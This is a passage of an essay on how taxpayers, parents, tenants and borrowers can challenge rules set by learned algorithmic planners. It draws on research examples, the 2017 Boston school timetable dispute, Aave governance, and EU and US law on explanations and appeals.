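| Simulated people | Nobody in the simulator owns a shop or can close one | Her trade association needs a list of simulated occupations and actions | A public consultation | Add shopkeepers and retrain |
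| Levers | The planner could raise her rate but could not tax commercial property | Members of parliament need the list of levers and their limits | Parliament | New levers or tighter limits |
| Reward | The score ignores sudden changes in people's bills | Voters need the full formula, with worked examples | Parliament, or a constitutional court if the formula discriminates | A new formula and retraining |
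| Training run | Another run might have left her rate at 30% | An auditor needs the code and the results of every run | The national audit office | More runs, with the new rate suspended meanwhile |
| Decision | The minister exceeded the law or ignored evidence | Her lawyer needs the minister's reasons and legal basis | A court | Annulment and a refund |

The shopkeeper can also dispute her own tax record. If the tax office has counted a loan as income, a tribunal can correct her bill. But correcting one record among millions would not change the 45% rate.

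It is easy to overlook that a learned tax rate can vary from one training run to another. Zheng and colleagues made five or ten runs in each setting, and the resulting taxes were typically 0.15 apart, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two rates in each bracket. If all seven rates differed equally, each would differ by about 6 percentage points. If only one rate differed, the gap would be 15 points, as large as the shopkeeper's whole increase. She therefore needs to know the rate for her own bracket in every run.

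Her tax may not fall even if she wins. If she persuades the ministry to add shopkeepers to the simulator, retraining the planner might produce a rate of 35%, 45% or 50%. Only a successful challenge to the decision itself is likely to get her money back, and the ministry could then lawfully adopt the same rate again.

### A rate that anyone can read and nobody can explain

A shopkeeper who sees that her tax rate is 45% can't find out why. Zheng and colleagues had no intuitive explanation for their planner's tax schedules either. They treat the differences between settings as evidence that the planner adapts to each economy, but an odd rate could also come from a simulator error or an unlucky training run, and nobody could tell which from the schedule alone.

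A taxpayer can't predict next year's tax rate. The planner is a neural network that takes in people's incomes, market prices and other figures and produces new rates each year. Publishing the network wouldn't let her work out what it would do if, for example, incomes in her town fell.

Researchers can estimate how much each input influenced a network's output. Aldridge and colleagues did this for the systems they trained to sort building complaints in New York. In one system, whether an elevator complaint came from Washington Heights and Inwood, a mostly Latino, lower-income part of Manhattan, was among the five most influential inputs. The researchers link this to the area's many unresolved complaints but warn that such inputs also reflect who lives there. Residents could use this result to ask a precise question about discrimination, but it would not show whether giving their neighbourhood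 that influence was justified.

### A simpler rule for a shared pool

A government could also take ideas from the learned rule but adopt a simpler one. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried this in a four-player game.

The players share a pool that starts at 200 units. Each round, a manager divides units from the pool among them, and each player decides how much to give back. Whatever they give back grows by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200. If everyone keeps 29% of each offer, the pool lasts indefinitely. Each player can earn more in the short run by keeping more, but if they all do so, the pool runs out.

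The researchers first tested three simple rules, with 40 groups playing up to 40 rounds under each. When the manager offered equal shares, only 5% of groups still had a pool at the end. When the manager paid players in proportion to what they had just given back, 60% did. But anyone who gave back nothing received nothing from then on, and no group finished with all four players still taking part. An even mix of these two rules kept all four players playing in 30% of groups and failed in the rest.

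The researchers then trained a planner on virtual players that imitated people, rewarding it for the total amount the players kept. In 40 new groups of real people, players kept about 150% more than under the proportional rule. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini index of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The pool survived in 65% of groups, but all four players were still taking part in only about 36% of groups, slightly more than under the mixture.

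When the researchers studied the planner's behaviour, they found that it shared the pool more equally when the pool was fuller. It also shut out players who gave back nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. They turned the first of these patterns into a formula:

offer = w × pool / 4 + (1 − w) × pool × player's share of the last round's returns

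w = (pool / 200)^22

They chose the exponent, 22, by testing about 100 values on the virtual players. The formula gives these offers:

| Pool | Part shared equally (w) | Offer to a player who gave back nothing | Offer to a player who gave back half the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 | 80 |
| 180 | 10% | 4 | 86 |
| 150 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 75 |

A player who has been shut out can see from this table when they will get another chance, which they couldn't learn from the planner's network.

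In a second experiment, again with 40 groups per rule, players kept about as much under the formula as under the planner, and their earnings were more equal under the formula. In a third, with 80 groups per rule, players kept more under a retrained planner, but their earnings were again more equal under the formula. Players rated the formula fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

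The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because each player rated only the manager they had played with and the researchers told the two groups different things. Players under the formula read a description of how it worked, while players under the planner read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The players may have liked the formula, the explanation or the more equal results. A better test would also have given the planner's players a summary of its behaviour.

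Players in the experiment knew roughly how the formula worked, and it still kept the pool going about as well as the planner did. This is some evidence against a common argument for secrecy, that people will exploit a rule once they understand it.

In the third experiment, players kept less under the simpler rule, though Koster and colleagues call the difference slight. A government could estimate the same kind of loss for a tax. If a learned schedule scores 100 in the simulator and a simple two-rate tax scores 97, the simple tax appears to be 3 points worse. But if the simulator's errors are larger than that, the government has no good evidence that the simple tax is worse at all. If the simple tax scores only 80, the minister has a reason to prefer the learned schedule, and the shopkeeper can ask which feature of the economy accounts for the 20-point difference.

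Some learned rules may not simplify as well as the one in the pool game, where one number, the size of the pool, accounted for much of the planner's success. The AI Economist's taxes, for example, depended partly on which workers started near which materials. Zheng and colleagues suggest that simpler taxes achieve less welfare, but leave measuring the difference to later work.

### How families in Boston stopped a new timetable

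In 2017 Boston's public schools asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to redesign their bus routes and start times. The researchers' program used conventional optimisation, not reinforcement learning, to search for the timetable that best met several stated aims, including more sleep for teenagers, lower costs and a fairer distribution of good start times. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the program took about 30 minutes to do work that had taken staff weeks.

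The plan met its own aims. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the share of students in grades 7 to 12 starting at 8 a.m. or later would have risen from 27% to more than 94%. About 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most popular slot. Under the existing timetable, 39% of white students started then, and they were the only group for whom it was the most common slot.

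But WBUR (2017) reported that the plan would have given 105 of the city's 125 schools new times, and that some younger children would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Parents objected that they would have to pay for after-school care if school finished earlier. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and about 80 testified against the plan. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights group, also opposed it, because poorer families would find it harder to rearrange their days.

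The superintendent withdrew the times about two weeks after the district announced them. He wrote that they had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017).

The parents didn't need to understand the program to win. They could see what a 7:15 start would do to their mornings. Thousands of families found out at the same time, nine months before the change was due. They also knew which official could withdraw the plan, and they could confront him at a public meeting.

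A tax planner might offer none of these advantages. If it raised the shopkeeper's rate by half a point a month, the rate would reach 45% after 30 months with no single announcement for people to protest. If each change took effect immediately, she would learn of it only when she was already paying the new rate.

After the Boston protest, the district kept the new bus routes, which saved $3 million to $5 million a year, but gave up the fairer timetable and as much as $15 million in further savings. The superintendent said the existing times still contained "institutional inequities", according to WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*. Challenging the program's objective instead of the district's decision might have served more families, because the researchers could have added a penalty for large changes and run the program again.

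The district had already reached about 10,000 people through 17 meetings and other outreach, but it had not clearly explained how individual schedules would change or let families experiment with the model. An article in The Regulatory Review argues that the city should have asked for a "due process tool" showing how a change for one family or neighbourhood would affect everyone else. With such a tool, families might have chosen a more stable and less equal timetable, though the article says many might have rejected any version.

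Protest also favours people who have time for it. The MIT researchers noticed that most critics at the meeting came from wealthier areas. The NAACP's opposition suggests that the objections were more widely shared, but people harmed by a planner will not always have such an ally.

### Building a challenge into the system

In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, documents that record what a learning system optimises, why its designers chose that aim and how they will monitor its effects. The designers update the report whenever they change the system, so the shopkeeper's trade association could use one to find out that the ministry had changed the reward in March. But nobody would have to answer the association's objections. The report would also omit any value judgement the designers hadn't noticed, which might include one like the AI Economist's zero weight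 on the richest worker's coins.

Open simulators let outsiders find what the designers missed. Zheng and colleagues want any policy based on economic simulation to rest on code that people can inspect. They warn that somebody could use a more advanced system to increase inequality and hide this behind its results. But the team that found the tariff flaw in the climate simulator had the skill and computing power to train on it for 100,000 runs. A shopkeeper who lacks both would need a public office to rerun the simulator on request with different assumptions, such as allowing shops to close. That office could also use confidential tax records that the government can't publish.

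Affected people can also help to write the reward. Aldridge and colleagues consulted tenant groups in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn, who complained that the city acknowledged problems without visibly following them up. Partly because of these conversations, the researchers added the retention of housing units to a reward that also covers speed, cost and fairness. How much such an addition helps tenants depends on its weight. If housing retention counted for 1% of the reward, it would have little influence on which complaints inspectors saw first.

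Aldridge and colleagues also recommend that the city set conditions in advance for suspending the system. They suggest suspending it if the gap between groups exceeds 5 percentage points. For example, the city would suspend the system if it correctly escalated 30% of estimated problems in richer areas and 24% in poorer ones. No tenant would have to win a case first, though someone independent of the department would need to check the figures. The system is a prototype, so nobody has tested whether a city would obey such a rule.

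A limit on how far a rule can move gives people time to react, but its effect depends on the starting point from which the movement is measured. If the planner may move the shopkeeper's rate by 2 points from the previous year's, it can add 15 points in eight years. If it may move the rate by 2 points from the 30% that parliament last approved, it can't go above 32% without another vote. Zhang and colleagues measure their limit from an initial rule, although their apple-picking example doesn't use the limit. Any limit should apply only to the planner, so that parliament can reverse a mistake at once.

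If the new rate has an expiry date, the government has to justify keeping it, even if the shopkeeper never challenges it. If parliament doesn't renew the 45% rate after a year, the rate returns to 30%. As the Section 122 tariffs showed, a government can get round an expiry date by using another law, so the expiry rule would also have to stop the planner from issuing nearly the same rate the next day.

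A human veto is another safeguard, though Zhang and colleagues write that the ability of human experts to intervene is "still to be determined". A minister who is told only that 45% scored highest has little basis for a veto, and may also want the revenue. The people who pay could also hold a veto. In Switzerland, 50,000 citizens can force a referendum on a new federal law by signing a petition within 100 days. Boston's petition had no such legal force, so it depended on the superintendent giving way.

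### Three weeks on a forum

Some blockchain protocols already have a public procedure for challenging a parameter. In January 2021, members of one such protocol, Aave, debated for three weeks whether to raise the liquidation threshold for its own token, which would have let borrowers owe more against the token before facing liquidation. The member who proposed the change compared the token's recent price performance with that of another token, but the proposal failed.

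Xu and colleagues consider this process slow and vulnerable to collusion. They show that Aave's parameters often stayed the same while market conditions changed sharply. Their planner, by contrast, trains in about 20 minutes on a laptop.

Their criticism of the vote is fair, because a borrower who holds no governance tokens can argue on the forum but can't vote. Still, people on the forum at least have to give their reasons in public, where others can answer them. If the planner changed the parameter directly, the borrower would have nobody to persuade.

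Speed matters most during an attack, when an attacker can empty a pool long before a debate ends. A protocol could let the planner tighten limits on new loans immediately, with the change lapsing after two weeks unless token holders confirmed it. The change would not expose existing borrowers to sudden liquidation, and forum members could examine the reasons for it before it became permanent.

### Which legal rights reach a general rule?

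Most legal rights to an explanation cover decisions about one person. EU data protection law gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible account of how the system used their data. If a computer issued the shopkeeper's bill, she might be told that it recorded an income of $60,000 and applied a rate of 45% above $50,000. She would still not know why the rate was 45%. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on certain high-risk systems, but its list of those systems does not include ones that set tax rates.

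She would normally challenge the rate itself in a national court, since EU countries set their own income taxes. In an encouraging precedent from 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for identifying people at risk of committing welfare fraud. Campaign groups won without having to prove that SyRI had misjudged a particular person. The court found that the government had disclosed too little for anyone to check how the system worked. But it based its ruling on the right to privacy, which might not help against a planner that uses only economy-wide totals.

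The EU sets tariffs for its member states. Its treaties require it to give reasons for its legal acts, and that would include an act setting a learned tariff. But individuals can rarely challenge general EU legislation directly. An importer would usually have to dispute a customs bill in a national court and ask that court to refer the question of the tariff's validity to the Court of Justice.

In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that property owners in Denver were entitled to a hearing before the city charged them individually for paving a street. In 1915 it held that Colorado could raise the valuation of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing any owner. The court reasoned that when a change affects everyone, people are protected by their power over those who make the rule. The shopkeeper's rate is much closer to the 1915 case.

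She would have stronger rights if a federal agency had made the rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Courts can set aside an arbitrary rule, and they have often required agencies to disclose the technical material behind their rules. A trade association could therefore ask for the simulator and the reward function, and object that the simulator contained no shops.

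A successful challenge might produce a better explanation of the rule but leave the rule unchanged. In 2022 the US Court of International Trade found that the Office of the US Trade Representative had not adequately answered comments on its tariffs on Chinese goods. The court left the tariffs in place while the agency wrote a fuller explanation, and accepted that explanation the following year.

The Act doesn't apply to Congress, so Congress could enact a learned tax schedule without publishing its reasons. Courts would generally uphold the schedule if any rational purpose could support it. A vote in Congress would give the tax its best claim to legitimacy, but taxpayers would have fewer legal rights to see how the planner had produced it unless Congress wrote those rights into the law.
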